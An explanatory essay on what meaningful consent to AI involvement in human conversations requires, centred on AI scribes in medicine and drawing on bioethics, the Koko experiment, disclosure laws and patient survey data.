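# What meaningful consent to AI involvement in a human interaction requires

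## What consent is and how an AI can take part in a conversation

Consent is permission that makes acceptable something that would otherwise wrong the person giving it. Doctors, lawyers and philosophers have studied it mostly in medicine and medical research, where it is called informed consent. The same idea now applies to AI involvement, meaning the use of AI systems that record, summarise, draft, suggest or speak in exchanges between people.

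In a typical case, a doctor puts a phone on the desk and says, "I use an AI to take notes, is that all right?" The patient nods and the visit begins. The software, called an AI scribe, listens to the conversation and drafts the clinical note.

A patient who nods when a doctor asks to use an AI scribe is probably agreeing to let the doctor switch it on. It is harder to say whether the patient is also agreeing to let a software company hold the audio for a month, or whether the nod meant anything beyond politeness. In NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026), Mara Gordon, a family physician in New Jersey, replies to a reader who had said yes to a scribe and later felt "a little freaked out". The reader's doctor had asked first and explained what the scribe was for, but the consent still lacked something, at least in hindsight.

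### What permission does

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as one person's agreement to another person's doing a particular thing, under a particular description. Consent changes what the other person may do. For example, a man may agree to a physician's touching his testicles as part of a cancer examination, but the same touch without his agreement is a serious wrong. The act need not be wise or good for the person who agrees to it. A competent adult can also refuse a treatment that every physician recommends, even one she has repeatedly accepted before, and the doctors must then leave her alone.

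When people consent to being recorded, it matters a good deal how the recording's purpose is described to them. In *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, the legal scholars Gerke and Simon (2025) describe a US chiropractor whose patients had signed forms allowing him to record them for medical purposes. He used the recordings to coach other chiropractors in talking patients into long courses of treatment. His patients had not consented to that use, and a court convicted him under the federal wiretap law.

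A patient who nods when a doctor mentions AI "taking notes" has also been given only a very short description of what the AI does. In *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, the American Medical Association (AMA) reported that a Washington judge ruled in 2026 that patients have no right to the audio an AI scribe captures, reasoning that it serves administrative purposes much as handwritten notes do. A patient could easily nod while assuming they have a right to the recording, and nothing in the doctor's question would correct the mistake.

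### The elements of consent

Bioethicists mostly agree that informed consent has five elements. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, list them as disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself. Some writers call the last element "decision", while Faden and Beauchamp describe it as authorization.

Competence is the ability to perform a task, in this case making a decision. Faden and Beauchamp argue that it varies with the task and over time. Someone may be able to decide about a simple, low-risk procedure but not a complicated one, and a patient who cannot decide during a manic episode may be able to a month later. Most adults at a routine visit can decide whether to allow an AI scribe.

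Disclosure is telling the person what someone proposes to do, as in "I use an AI to take notes." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three standards that courts and ethicists have used to judge whether a disclosure is enough: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what this particular patient would want to know given her own concerns. The same disclosure about an AI scribe can meet one standard and fail another. A patient who is about to describe illegal drug use cares very much where the audio goes, while one with a sprained ankle may not.

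Understanding is what the person takes in, and it can be poor even after a good disclosure. People who join drug trials often do not grasp that they may receive a placebo, even when the researchers have told them so in plain language. Voluntariness means that nobody else forces or controls the choice.

Authorization is the easiest element of consent to overlook because it looks the same from the outside as mere assent, which Faden and Beauchamp distinguish from it. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal goes along with it but doesn't permit it, because the child isn't drawing on any authority of their own. To authorize something is to use one's own right to decide, give another person the right to proceed, and take on some responsibility for what follows. Patients often only submit. When a patient nods to a doctor whose thumb is already on the record button, the nod could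 be either authorization or submission.

Faden and Beauchamp argue that the five elements do not define consent, because the list grew out of medical custom and malpractice law and so gives disclosure too large a place. A physician who undergoes a procedure she performs every week can give well-informed consent without having it explained to her. Likewise, an engineer who builds AI scribes can consent to her doctor using one without an explanation. Faden and Beauchamp's own definition omits disclosure and has four conditions: a person intentionally authorizes a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others. They chose the word "substantial" deliberately, because they reject the view that true consent is an unreachable ideal. On their account, a patient can permit speech recognition without knowing how it works.

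### Autonomous authorization and effective consent

Faden and Beauchamp distinguish two meanings of "informed consent", and much confusion comes from switching between them. One is the autonomous authorization just defined. The other, which they call effective consent, is whatever satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature, a witness, or a one-day wait before surgery.

A person can authorize something without giving legally effective consent, and the reverse is also possible. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, a nineteen-year-old who, after long thought, gives a kidney to her injured twin in a state where the legal age for consenting to surgery is twenty-one. She has authorized the operation as fully as anyone could, but her consent is not legally effective, so her parents sue. Faden and Beauchamp also cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form counted as valid consent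 if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient who signed it did not.

A patient who knows the product well and tells the doctor to go ahead, but never signs the hospital's form, is in Carol's position. Gerke and Simon discuss a hypothetical patient, XY, who has the opposite problem. XY wants to ask a new doctor whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing some symptoms, does not want that conversation recorded, and so declines the scribe on the consent form. At the visit, a medical assistant remarks that most patients consent. The doctor explains that they now rely on the technology and asks whether XY has a specific concern. XY gives in. When the doctor later asks if there are any other questions, XY raises none, and the drug use never comes up. The hospital can record XY's consent, even though XY had already decided to refuse.

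Faden and Beauchamp judge institutional consent rules against the benchmark of autonomous authorization. Other things being equal, they prefer rules that produce more genuine authorizations, reject fewer of them on technicalities, and accept less consent that isn't genuine. They allow that burdens on staff and research and harm to patients' welfare also count. They leave open whether minimal-risk procedures should need a consent rule at all, a question now disputed for AI scribes. They place the burden of proof on anyone who wants rules that depart far from the benchmark.

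Miller and Wertheimer (2011), in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, argue that consent can be valid without being an autonomous authorization, provided that the parties have dealt fairly with each other. They developed this view mainly for clinical research. A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the view appealing. A patient receives a simple explanation that she could follow if she tried, but she doesn't try, and she agrees anyway. It seems harsh to say that the doctor who then proceeds has wronged her. The objection is that a doctor who notices that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk ought to explain again, even if the first explanation was fair, and fairness alone does not account for that duty.

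The two accounts differ less than one might expect about the nod in the consulting room. They disagree about a patient who gets a good explanation and ignores it. On either account, a patient has a complaint if the explanation is a single sentence that mentions neither the recording nor the company that processes it, though the strength of the complaint depends on how much is at stake in the conversation.

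### Forms of AI involvement

Scribes are only one way for an AI to take part, and the forms differ in how much they change the exchange.

The mildest form of AI involvement is recording and summarising, as medical scribes and notetakers in work meetings do. People still do all the talking, but a full record now exists, at least for a while, and software writes the first account of what they said. That account can contain serious errors. Gordon describes a patient with metastatic cancer who, despite many conversations with his doctors, did not believe he had it. Her scribe's draft stated that he had been misdiagnosed. Scribes are also known to confuse "I do" with "I do not", which is dangerous when a patient is talking about chest pain.

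An AI can also draft one party's words. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 19% of US physicians said they used AI to draft replies to patients' online messages. The bioethicists Athmeya Jayaram and Kellie Owens, in the Hastings Center's *AI in Healthcare*, point out that patients expect such a message to carry a person's judgement, so sending an AI's draft under the clinician's name could amount to deception. They add that some patients may accept or even prefer these drafts if the answers come faster. Asking for consent is also awkward. The start of a visit is a natural time to ask about an AI scribe, but the recipient of a message sees it only after the AI has helped write it. The same is true of a letter of sympathy that a friend wrote with a chatbot.

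An AI can also advise one party in real time. In the AMA's survey, 17% of physicians reported using AI to assist with diagnosis. The patient hears only the doctor and has no way of noticing that part of the reasoning may come from software. Jayaram and Owens warn of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's conclusion, which would give the AI's advice more influence than it appears to have.

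In the most involved case, the AI speaks in a person's place. Some health systems build triage chatbots into their patient portals, so a patient may get an answer that no clinician has read. If the chatbot wrongly reassures someone who then delays urgent care, it is unclear who is responsible. Consenting to a chatbot also means agreeing to have an AI as the other speaker, whereas consenting to an AI scribe means agreeing to something that happens alongside the conversation.

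A single product can fall into more than one of these categories. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) reports what British general practitioners (GPs) do with their scribes. Of the 216 current users who described their use, 86% mentioned documentation, 28% mentioned letters, referrals or messages to patients, and 9% mentioned help with clinical decisions, such as suggesting possible diagnoses. For that last group, "an AI to take notes" is an incomplete description, so a patient who agrees to it has not agreed to everything the doctor uses the AI for.

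### How an AI scribe works and how common it is

A microphone, often the one in the doctor's phone, records the visit, and speech-recognition software produces a transcript separated by speaker. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, then rewrites the transcript as a structured clinical note. The clinician reviews, edits and signs the draft. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, a paper on the Cleveland Clinic's scribes, includes this review as the last step in its definition of the technology. Gordon's app sends the recording to a secure cloud service, and most such systems delete the recording after a set period.

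AI scribes appeal to doctors because they could reduce the time spent on documentation. Clinicians spend up to half of their shifts at a computer and up to half of that time on documentation, according to *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*.

About three in ten US physicians now use these tools. The AMA found in January and February 2026 that 28% used AI to document visit notes, charts or billing codes. Doximity, an online network for physicians, found 29% using voice-based documentation tools in January 2026, up from 20% the previous April. Hospitals moved faster than individual doctors. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), a study by Emory University researchers, found that 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals using records software from Epic, the largest vendor, belonged to health systems that had introduced a scribe or were installing one by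 June 2025.

Clinicians who have access to an AI scribe don't always use it. One academic health system gave the tool to more than 2,400 clinicians in January 2025, and by the end of March it had contributed to 20.1% of visit notes, according to *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026). At Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, 7,260 physicians used scribes in over 2.5 million visits within 63 weeks, but the top third of users accounted for 89% of the activity, according to Permanente Medicine's *AI scribes save physicians time, improve patient interactions and work satisfaction*.

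Survey results elsewhere vary widely. Derksen and colleagues found that 40% of 598 British GPs currently used a scribe, while Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, found 14% of 1,003 in August 2025. The gap is probably partly due to who answered. A third of the GPs in Derksen and colleagues' survey train other GPs, a group with especially high use, and Blease and colleagues call their respondents a convenience sample. In Australia, Wisbey (2025), in *GPs' AI scribe use doubles in one year*, reported that use among GPs rose from 22% to 40% between August 2024 and November 2025. The Medical Republic, in *How many GPs are actually using AI scribes?*, reported 18.7% of 1,535 and warned that surveys define "use" differently. The true figures are uncertain, but a patient in any of these countries could plausibly encounter a scribe at their next appointment.

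### Why the evidence comes from bioethics

Few people have studied consent to AI in ordinary conversation, but bioethicists have spent decades studying consent in medicine and research. They have tested what patients and research volunteers understand after an explanation, and counted how many refuse when asked. They have also argued over what silence means, because some health systems test incoming patients for HIV, or take organs from the dead, unless the person has objected. In a survey that Faden and Beauchamp cite, 21% of Americans said they did not know what "informed consent" meant, and one of the most common answers was that it meant letting the doctor do whatever he thought best.

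Some data of the same kind already exist for scribes, including the low refusal rates that GPs report. The comparison with older medical practices helps interpret these numbers.

The comparison with medical consent has limits. Faden and Beauchamp confine the term "informed consent" to medicine and research, and note that people who draw up contracts or leases speak of "express written consent" instead. Much of the case for strict consent in medicine also rests on the idea that touching someone without permission is wrong even when it does no harm. A recording touches nobody, but it reaches the private sphere, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places alongside the body as something that others may not substantially enter without permission. An AI notetaker is therefore closer to research on stored tissue and health records than to surgery, because in such research the person's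 health is not at stake and the worry is about who uses the material and for what.

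## When telling people is enough and when their permission is needed

Someone who uses AI while dealing with another person may not need to mention it, may need to disclose it, or may need the other person's permission. Few patients expect a doctor to mention the spell-checker in her email program. A clinic that puts up a notice about its AI scribes has disclosed them. A doctor who asks a patient "Is that all right?" before using a scribe, and waits for the answer, has asked for permission, and she has to be willing to work without the scribe if the patient says no.

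Disclosure alone cannot be consent, because consent has to come from the patient. The doctor's disclosure is complete once the patient has heard or read the information. Suppose a patient with a fever reads the notice about scribes, dislikes it, and sits down anyway because she needs to see someone. The clinic has disclosed, but it is doubtful that she has permitted anything. Some people would say she agreed by staying, but that depends on when silence can count as agreement, a question doctors faced long before AI.

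Disclosure can also leave people with no choice to make. If a hospital tells patients that software checks every X-ray, and has no other way of reading them, a patient who objects can only go elsewhere. Disclosure is still useful, because someone who knows that a microphone is on can avoid saying anything private, and someone who knows that software drafted a message may read it more sceptically. But Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* that a patient may know that a doctor is using a language model without knowing whether it merely summarises information or largely shapes the decision.

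### The Koko experiment

Koko is a nonprofit whose online service lets people in distress exchange short, anonymous messages of support. In October 2022 it let the people writing replies use drafts from GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. The following January, its co-founder Rob Morris wrote on Twitter that the trial had provided support to about 4,000 people and covered about 30,000 messages. He reported that recipients rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than purely human ones, and that response times fell by half. Koko had nevertheless withdrawn the feature. Morris wrote that it stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write the messages, because "simulated empathy feels weird, empty".

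Many readers took this to mean that Koko had hidden the AI from its users and revealed it later. Morris denied it. In Koko's *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023), he wrote that whenever a helper used GPT-3, the recipient saw that "Koko Bot" had helped. NBC News's *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023) gives the notification's wording as "Someone replied to your post! (written in collaboration with Koko Bot)". Morris also told Gizmodo, for *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, that by the "people" who learned about the machine he meant himself and his team, and that Koko had explained the bot when users signed up.

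Even on Morris's account, recipients learned little from the notice. Koko's users already dealt with Koko Bot all the time, because it asked them about their problem and passed their post to a stranger. A recipient could easily have assumed that "in collaboration with Koko Bot" referred to this routine, and not guessed that a language model might have composed the whole message. Edwards reported in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that Koko's administrators had also promised to connect users with "real people who truly get you". Morris had no official data to share on the test, so nobody outside Koko can check how recipients understood the notice.

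Recipients had no way to ask for a reply without AI. Morris told NBC News that someone who got a message "could choose to skip it and not read it", so a person in distress could avoid the AI only by giving up the help. He later called the feature "opt-in" in a tweet quoted in Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice*. But the person who opted in seems to have been the helper, who could use the AI's draft or write a reply unaided.

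Emma Bedor Hiland, a communications scholar, argued in The Hastings Center's *ChatGPT in the Clinic* that Koko had enrolled its users in a study with no chance to opt out and had denied them the human contact they came for. She also wrote that users rated the messages lower after learning about the AI, but Morris's later explanation contradicts this. If Morris is right, the charge of concealment is much weaker, but the complaint that Koko never asked users for permission still stands.

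Morris answered the question of consent on legal grounds, telling Vice (*Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling*, 2023) that the trial would count as exempt research at a university because it added no risk and Koko collected no identifying information. US rules on human research mostly apply to institutions that receive federal money, and Koko received none. Alex John London, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, told NBC News that companies should have an ethics board review such experiments even when the law doesn't require it.

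### Sorting tools by risk and by what a patient can do

Koko could have asked its users, but a hospital could not ask patients' permission for every piece of software it uses. In the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, and her colleagues Danton Char and Sonnet Xu proposed a way to decide when to ask. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), they start from the legal rule that doctors must disclose what would matter to a reasonable patient. AI probably matters to many patients. In recent surveys, six in ten US adults expected to feel uneasy if their own doctor relied on it, and 63% said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified. Yet doctors rarely mention older decision aids, such as software that reads electrocardiograms.

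In the slides *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Mello gives two questions that a hospital should ask about each tool. The first is how great the risk of physical harm is, considering how dangerous the tool is, how likely its errors are to reach patients, and how bad the results could be. The second is whether patients have a meaningful opportunity to act on knowing about the tool, by opting out or behaving differently. If both the risk and the opportunity are high, the hospital should ask for consent. If only one is high, it should notify patients, and if both are low, it need do neither.

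Under this scheme, patients should be notified when AI drafts emails to them. Mello and her colleagues reason that a patient who knows about the AI is more likely to question something odd in the email. They apply the same reasoning to AI-written nursing summaries. A daughter who knows software wrote the note about her mother might log on, look for mistakes and alert the next nurse.

An earlier scheme by the researchers Rose and Shapiro uses the same three categories. Rose told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that patients should have more say over riskier AI, but that a formal consent process takes up clinicians' time and can confuse or worry patients.

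*Consent All the Way Down*, a commentary on Stanford Law School's website, criticizes the *JAMA* framework mainly for its reliance on human review. Mello and her colleagues judge a tool by the risk that remains after a clinician has checked its output, but they concede that clinicians are short of time, don't know the tools' weaknesses, and tend to defer to machines. If reviewers often miss errors, hospitals will wrongly class some dangerous tools as needing neither notice nor consent.

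Mello's slides include an invented case that she uses to discuss legal liability, but it also illustrates this problem. A hospital tool called VitalSign scans patients' records every 15 minutes for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Before the hospital introduced it, nurses screened every patient at the start of each shift. VitalSign misses Mr Park, whose normal readings are unusual, and his nurse notices his decline too late to save him. A hospital that relied on the nurse to catch what VitalSign missed would have underestimated the tool's risk.

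The commentary also questions whether hospitals can rate their tools. In a 2025 survey by the CHIME Foundation, only 8% of healthcare organisations were "very confident" that they could identify emerging AI risks. A hospital that can't assess a tool has an incentive to put it in the category that requires no work.

These objections are strong against the "neither" category, but they don't show that hospitals should ask for consent more often. If a hospital can't judge a tool, its patients almost certainly can't either, and signing a consent form won't protect them. The commentary proposes that intermediaries with the right expertise evaluate tools on patients' behalf, though its author admits that nobody has yet built such bodies in healthcare.

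Disclosure can also have drawbacks. Mello and her colleagues cite evidence that patients find AI-drafted messages more empathetic than physicians' own, but rate the same messages significantly lower after learning that AI drafted them. The commentary accepts this evidence but points out that it covers only a few uses, such as messaging and reading mammograms, and so can't justify silence about every other tool.

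Mello and her colleagues limited their framework to tools with human oversight because autonomous AI in healthcare is rare. It is more common in some poorer countries. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software can classify chest X-rays at sites with no trained reader. Patients do not learn that software made the judgement, and they have no formal way to request a human check. A missed case can leave a person untreated and infectious, so the two questions would call for at least a notice. But a notice would be of little use to patients unless the clinic also offered a human check.

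### Tools that consent cannot justify

In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (2025), Spector-Bagdady and London, who also commented on Koko, argue that hospitals may use consent to excuse medical AI tools that they should not be using. Permission can make an operation acceptable, but it doesn't correct an inaccurate diagnostic program. A doctor with good reason to think a tool is faulty should not use it, and asking the patient first doesn't change that, because the patient can't test it. Spector-Bagdady and London want hospitals to establish that a tool is safe, effective and fair before considering whether to ask permission.

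Once a tool has met that standard, Spector-Bagdady and London separate personal choices from the general running of a hospital. A patient can sensibly decide whether to talk to a screening chatbot before a therapy appointment. But a sepsis alert covers everyone in the ward, and neither patients nor clinicians can usually opt out of it. Asking each patient to sign for the alert would be like front-desk paperwork, which people must accept or go without care at that clinic. Spector-Bagdady and London group the alert with choosing equipment and setting rules for sterile operating rooms, which hospitals already do without asking each patient.

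This approach depends on hospitals doing the testing. Donahue, in *AI, Informed Consent, and Fallacious Reasoning*, doubts that they do. He cites a study finding that about 65% of US hospitals use AI-assisted predictive models and that fewer than half of those hospitals check them for bias. He concludes that no one should assume patients agree to such models merely because they are common, and that hospitals should tell patients and let them opt out.

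Donahue's figures support the demand for testing at least as well as they support an opt-out, because a patient who opts out of a biased model protects only herself. Telling patients would still help, because people who know about a model can ask whether anyone has checked it.

### Whether the tools are the user's own business

Someone who uses AI to write or take notes might say that this is nobody else's concern. A doctor doesn't ask permission to consult a textbook, nor does a friend before looking up how to word a condolence card. On this view, the other person is entitled to a good result and to a human who takes responsibility for it, but has no say in how that human works.

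Medical custom gives the argument some support, since doctors generally don't ask patients' permission to use tools that only help the doctor think. *How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient Relationship* goes further and claims that there is no precedent for asking permission before using technology to diagnose or treat patients, but patients routinely consent to scans and operations.

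Some patients also see AI as the doctor's own tool, like a plumber's tools. *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) reports this view from interviews at a hospital in Liège, Belgium, though another patient wanted the doctor to tell him about the AI. Of the 51 patients who answered the study's questionnaire, 45.1% were willing to have AI used in their own diagnosis, 45.1% were unsure, and 9.8% were unwilling.

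Temsah and colleagues accept part of the argument. They think patients have strong claims over their bodies, their health information and decisions that directly affect their care, but a weaker claim over the aids clinicians use to reason. They give a lot of weight to a patient's request that the hospital stop sending her data to an outside company, but less weight to a request that it maintain a separate service without AI, which would take up staff and money that other patients need. They compare a language model to a trainee who helps with an operation. The trainee is not a treatment the patient can accept or refuse, but the patient has an interest in knowing who took part.

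The "my own tools" argument works best when the tool takes nothing from the other person. A doctor who consults a textbook gives it no information about the patient. An AI scribe takes in the patient's voice and everything she says, and often processes them on a company's servers, so her claim concerns her own words and not only the doctor's methods.

The argument also weakens when people care about how something is done as well as the result. Morris compared Koko's AI-assisted messages to an e-card. Even if the words are the same, people may value a paper card more because somebody went to the shop, chose it and posted it.

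### A spell-checker, a scribe and a message of comfort

The positions agree that a writer need not mention using an ordinary spell-checker. It poses almost no risk of physical harm, the reader can do nothing useful with knowing it was used, and the writer remains responsible for every sentence. The answer could change if the program sends the text of a patient's letter to an outside company, because the patient would then have an interest in where the letter goes.

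Strictly applied, Mello's scheme might require only that patients be told about a scribe. They can easily opt out, since the doctor can type the note herself, but the risk of physical harm is arguably low if she checks the draft carefully. Yet the *JAMA* article includes a sample consent for a scribe. Asking is probably the right policy, though privacy is a better reason for it than physical harm. XY, the hypothetical patient who gave in after declining a scribe, was afraid of a record of drug use. If the scheme counted harm to privacy as well as to health, scribes would clearly need consent. Some US states also require everyone in a conversation to agree to a recording.

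Spector-Bagdady and London's objection to hollow requests doesn't apply to a scribe that the doctor is willing to switch off, though patients may still feel unable to say no. The doctor should also say more than "I use an AI to take notes," which at most tells patients that a tool is in use and what it does. Mello recommends telling them both of those things, along with roughly how the tool works, what the clinician's role is, why the organisation thinks the tool improves care, how the organisation monitors its performance, and what choices the patient has.

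Asking a grieving friend for permission to use AI in writing condolences makes little sense. Telling her could spoil the message, but that is a poor reason to keep quiet, because if she would think less of the message after learning how it was written, the information matters to her. A good deal depends on how much the AI contributed. Someone writing in a second language might use it to express a feeling they have already put into words, which is close to using a spell-checker. But sending a chatbot's paragraph unread lets the friend believe the sender made an effort that they didn't.

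An organisation like Koko, by contrast, meets its users before anyone has written to them. It could have asked each person at sign-up whether they wanted replies drafted with AI or only replies written entirely by people. Some would probably have chosen the AI-drafted replies, which came faster and got higher ratings.

### What current laws require

Most of the relevant laws require only disclosure. Sara Gerke, one of the legal scholars who devised XY's case, said in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that in most cases the general US law of informed consent does not necessarily oblige physicians even to disclose their use of AI. She favours "proportionate transparency" instead.

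In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, although lawmakers postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* divides the article into four duties, on AI that interacts with people, synthetic content, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and deepfakes. None of them requires anyone's permission. Suppliers of chatbots must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Suppliers of generative systems must mark the output as artificial in a machine-detectable form. For systems already on the market, that duty began only on 2 December 2026, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026).

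Article 50 clearly covers a triage chatbot that answers patients. It probably does not require a doctor to disclose an AI scribe that only listens, or to say that she used AI to draft an email she sent under her own name, because in both cases the patient is dealing with the doctor. Article 7 of Italy's Law No. 132/2025 goes further and requires clinicians to tell patients whenever they use AI in their care, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*.

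Under California's AB 3030, in effect since January 2025, a clinic that uses generative AI to produce a message about a patient's clinical information must include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human. The law exempts any message that a licensed provider has read and reviewed. So in the usual arrangement, where a doctor checks an AI draft before sending it, the clinic does not have to tell the patient about the AI. The exemption assumes that human review is reliable, an assumption that critics of Mello's framework reject.

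Among these laws, only Illinois's requires consent. The state's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, bars AI from conducting therapy but lets licensed therapists use it for support tasks such as keeping notes. If a therapist records or transcribes a session and uses AI in this way, she must first tell the client in writing that she will use it and for what purpose, and the client must agree in writing. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and the client can withdraw consent later. The Act does not apply to peer support, so it probably would not have required Koko to get its users' consent.

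## What people understand when they are told

A therapist in Illinois could meet the state's disclosure requirements in one sentence, and the client could agree in writing without knowing that a software company would receive the recording. How much this matters depends partly on how many people would have answered differently if they had known. Researchers at New York University (NYU) have roughly estimated that number for AI scribes.

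### A brief explanation and a fuller one

Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, studied an early trial of AI scribes at NYU Langone Health, a large hospital system in New York City. They asked to visit 34 clinicians who had used the scribes, and 18 agreed. The researchers watched these clinicians introduce the scribe to patients and interviewed them straight afterwards. They also recruited 103 of the hospital's patients through an app-based research platform and paid each $30 to complete an hour-long survey. All 103 said a doctor had already used a scribe at one of their visits.

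When given only basic information about the scribe, 84 of the 103 patients (81.6%) agreed to it. When given details about its AI features, data storage and the involvement of companies, 57 (55.3%) agreed, a drop of about a third.

Twenty-seven is the net increase in refusals. Nineteen patients refused after the brief explanation, and if the details led any of them to accept, more than 27 others must have switched to refusing.

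Other answers in the survey suggest that the scribe's vendor was a large part of the problem. Sixty-one patients (59.2%) did not want the vendor to have their data. Only 19 patients refused after the brief explanation, so at least 42 of the 84 who agreed must have objected to the vendor having their data. That means at least half of those who agreed were accepting a product that usually involves sharing data in a way they didn't want. At least 15 of the 57 who agreed after the fuller account also objected, but they had the chance to decide that the scribe was worth it.

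These are survey answers, and refusing a doctor face to face is harder. There was no separate control group, and the same patients seem to have judged both explanations, so some may have reacted to the contrast or guessed what the researchers were looking for. The fuller explanation added several facts at once, so it is unclear which ones put people off. Extra detail may itself be alarming. One physician told the researchers that patients sometimes reply, "Why do you have to ask me about this?", and that being asked makes them suspicious.

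The sample was small and unusual. More than eight in ten had finished college, nearly half reported household incomes of at least $100,000, and all of them spoke English. People who had always refused scribes were presumably missing, because the researchers sought patients who had experience with them. A study at another hospital could easily find a drop of 15 points or 40, but finding no drop would be surprising, because nearly all the patients said the missing facts mattered to their decision. Ninety-nine rated it important or very important to know how the hospital would use the audio, 99 wanted to know where it would go, and 101 wanted to know who could listen to it.

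### What patients ask about

Patients' willingness also depended on what they expected to talk about. Of the 103 NYU patients, 65 said a scribe would not change their behaviour in a routine physical examination. But 36 said they would probably censor themselves about mental health, 42 about sexual health and 53 about illegal activity. Eighty wanted to know whether discussing illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks, which a doctor is unlikely to be able to answer on the spot.

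The patients' comfort also depended on the scribe's task. Sixty-five were comfortable with software writing the routine note, 44 with AI-supported reasoning about treatment, and 31 with AI-supported diagnosis.

A larger survey from California found different worries. *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology* (Leiserowitz et al., 2025) reports a survey emailed to 9,171 primary care patients of UC Davis Health in early 2024, before the hospital system introduced scribes. Of the 1,893 who completed it, 48% expected a scribe to improve their visits, 33% were neutral and 19% expected it to make them worse. Among 1,330 comments about concerns, 39% were about the accuracy of the notes, 15% about privacy and security, and 13% about being recorded.

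Privacy was a much bigger worry at NYU, likely in part because of what the researchers told people. The description UC Davis gave its patients said that a tool resembling a cell phone would listen to the conversation and create notes, which the physician would review. It didn't mention an outside company or the storage of recordings. People who don't know that a company receives the audio have no particular reason to ask about the company.

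Patients in the UC Davis survey also had to guess how well the AI scribe worked. Accuracy was their most common concern and the second most common benefit they named, making up 28% of 1,567 positive comments. Some expected a scribe to miss nothing, while others expected it to get things wrong. Both groups were partly right, because scribes capture a lot that a busy doctor would leave out but also make dangerous mistakes.

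The survey had a 20% response rate, and 87% of respondents were over 50, so the percentages probably don't hold for the hospital's patients as a whole, as Leiserowitz and colleagues acknowledge. Their use of the NYU study is harder to defend. They cite it to support their view that most patients would accept a scribe if the doctor gave appropriate education and asked permission first. But they quote only the 81.6% who agreed after the brief explanation, and leave out that only 55.3% agreed after the longer one.

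*Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes* reports that most patients surveyed after their visits found the AI scribe helpful and wanted it used again. But most respondents were 70 or older, and the survey did not ask about privacy or trust. A patient can be pleased that the doctor looked at her instead of a screen and still not know where the recording went.

Few patients claim to know much about AI scribes. In *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026) surveyed a small convenience sample of people waiting at a fracture clinic in an English hospital. Of the 54 who answered these questions, 24 had heard of the technology. Six said they understood it very well, while 28 chose "not really" or "not at all". People often overrate their own understanding, so the true level was probably lower.

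Doctors often know little more than patients about how AI scribes handle data. One NYU physician was uncomfortable to learn from the product team that the vendor would store data for up to a year and study transcripts to improve the product. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family doctors around Toronto, most of whom had chosen a scribe without formal training in how it handled data. One did not feel able to answer fully when patients with mental or sexual health concerns asked where the data went and who could see it. The same doctor spent two to five minutes of each new patient's 10-to-15-minute visit explaining the scribe.

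### What volunteers in medical research take in

Giving people more information helps only if they understand it. Lawrence and colleagues counted how many patients agreed, but did not report testing whether the patients could repeat what they had read. Medical researchers have tested this many times, mostly with people who join clinical trials.

Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015) combined 103 studies in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* and found that understanding had not improved in 30 years. About three-quarters of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time (75.8%) and that taking part was voluntary (74.7%). Roughly two-thirds understood the confidentiality of their information (66.2%) and the risks and side effects (67.0%), though only 54.9% could name at least one risk. About half understood placebos (53.3%) or randomisation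 (52.1%), the use of chance to decide who gets which treatment.

People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In one of the 14 questionnaire studies reviewed in *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), 51.4% of patients in rheumatology trials in Argentina rated their knowledge of their trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high when tested. More than 80% recalled reading the whole consent form. So a patient's "Yes" to a doctor's "Does that make sense?" is weak evidence that the patient understood.

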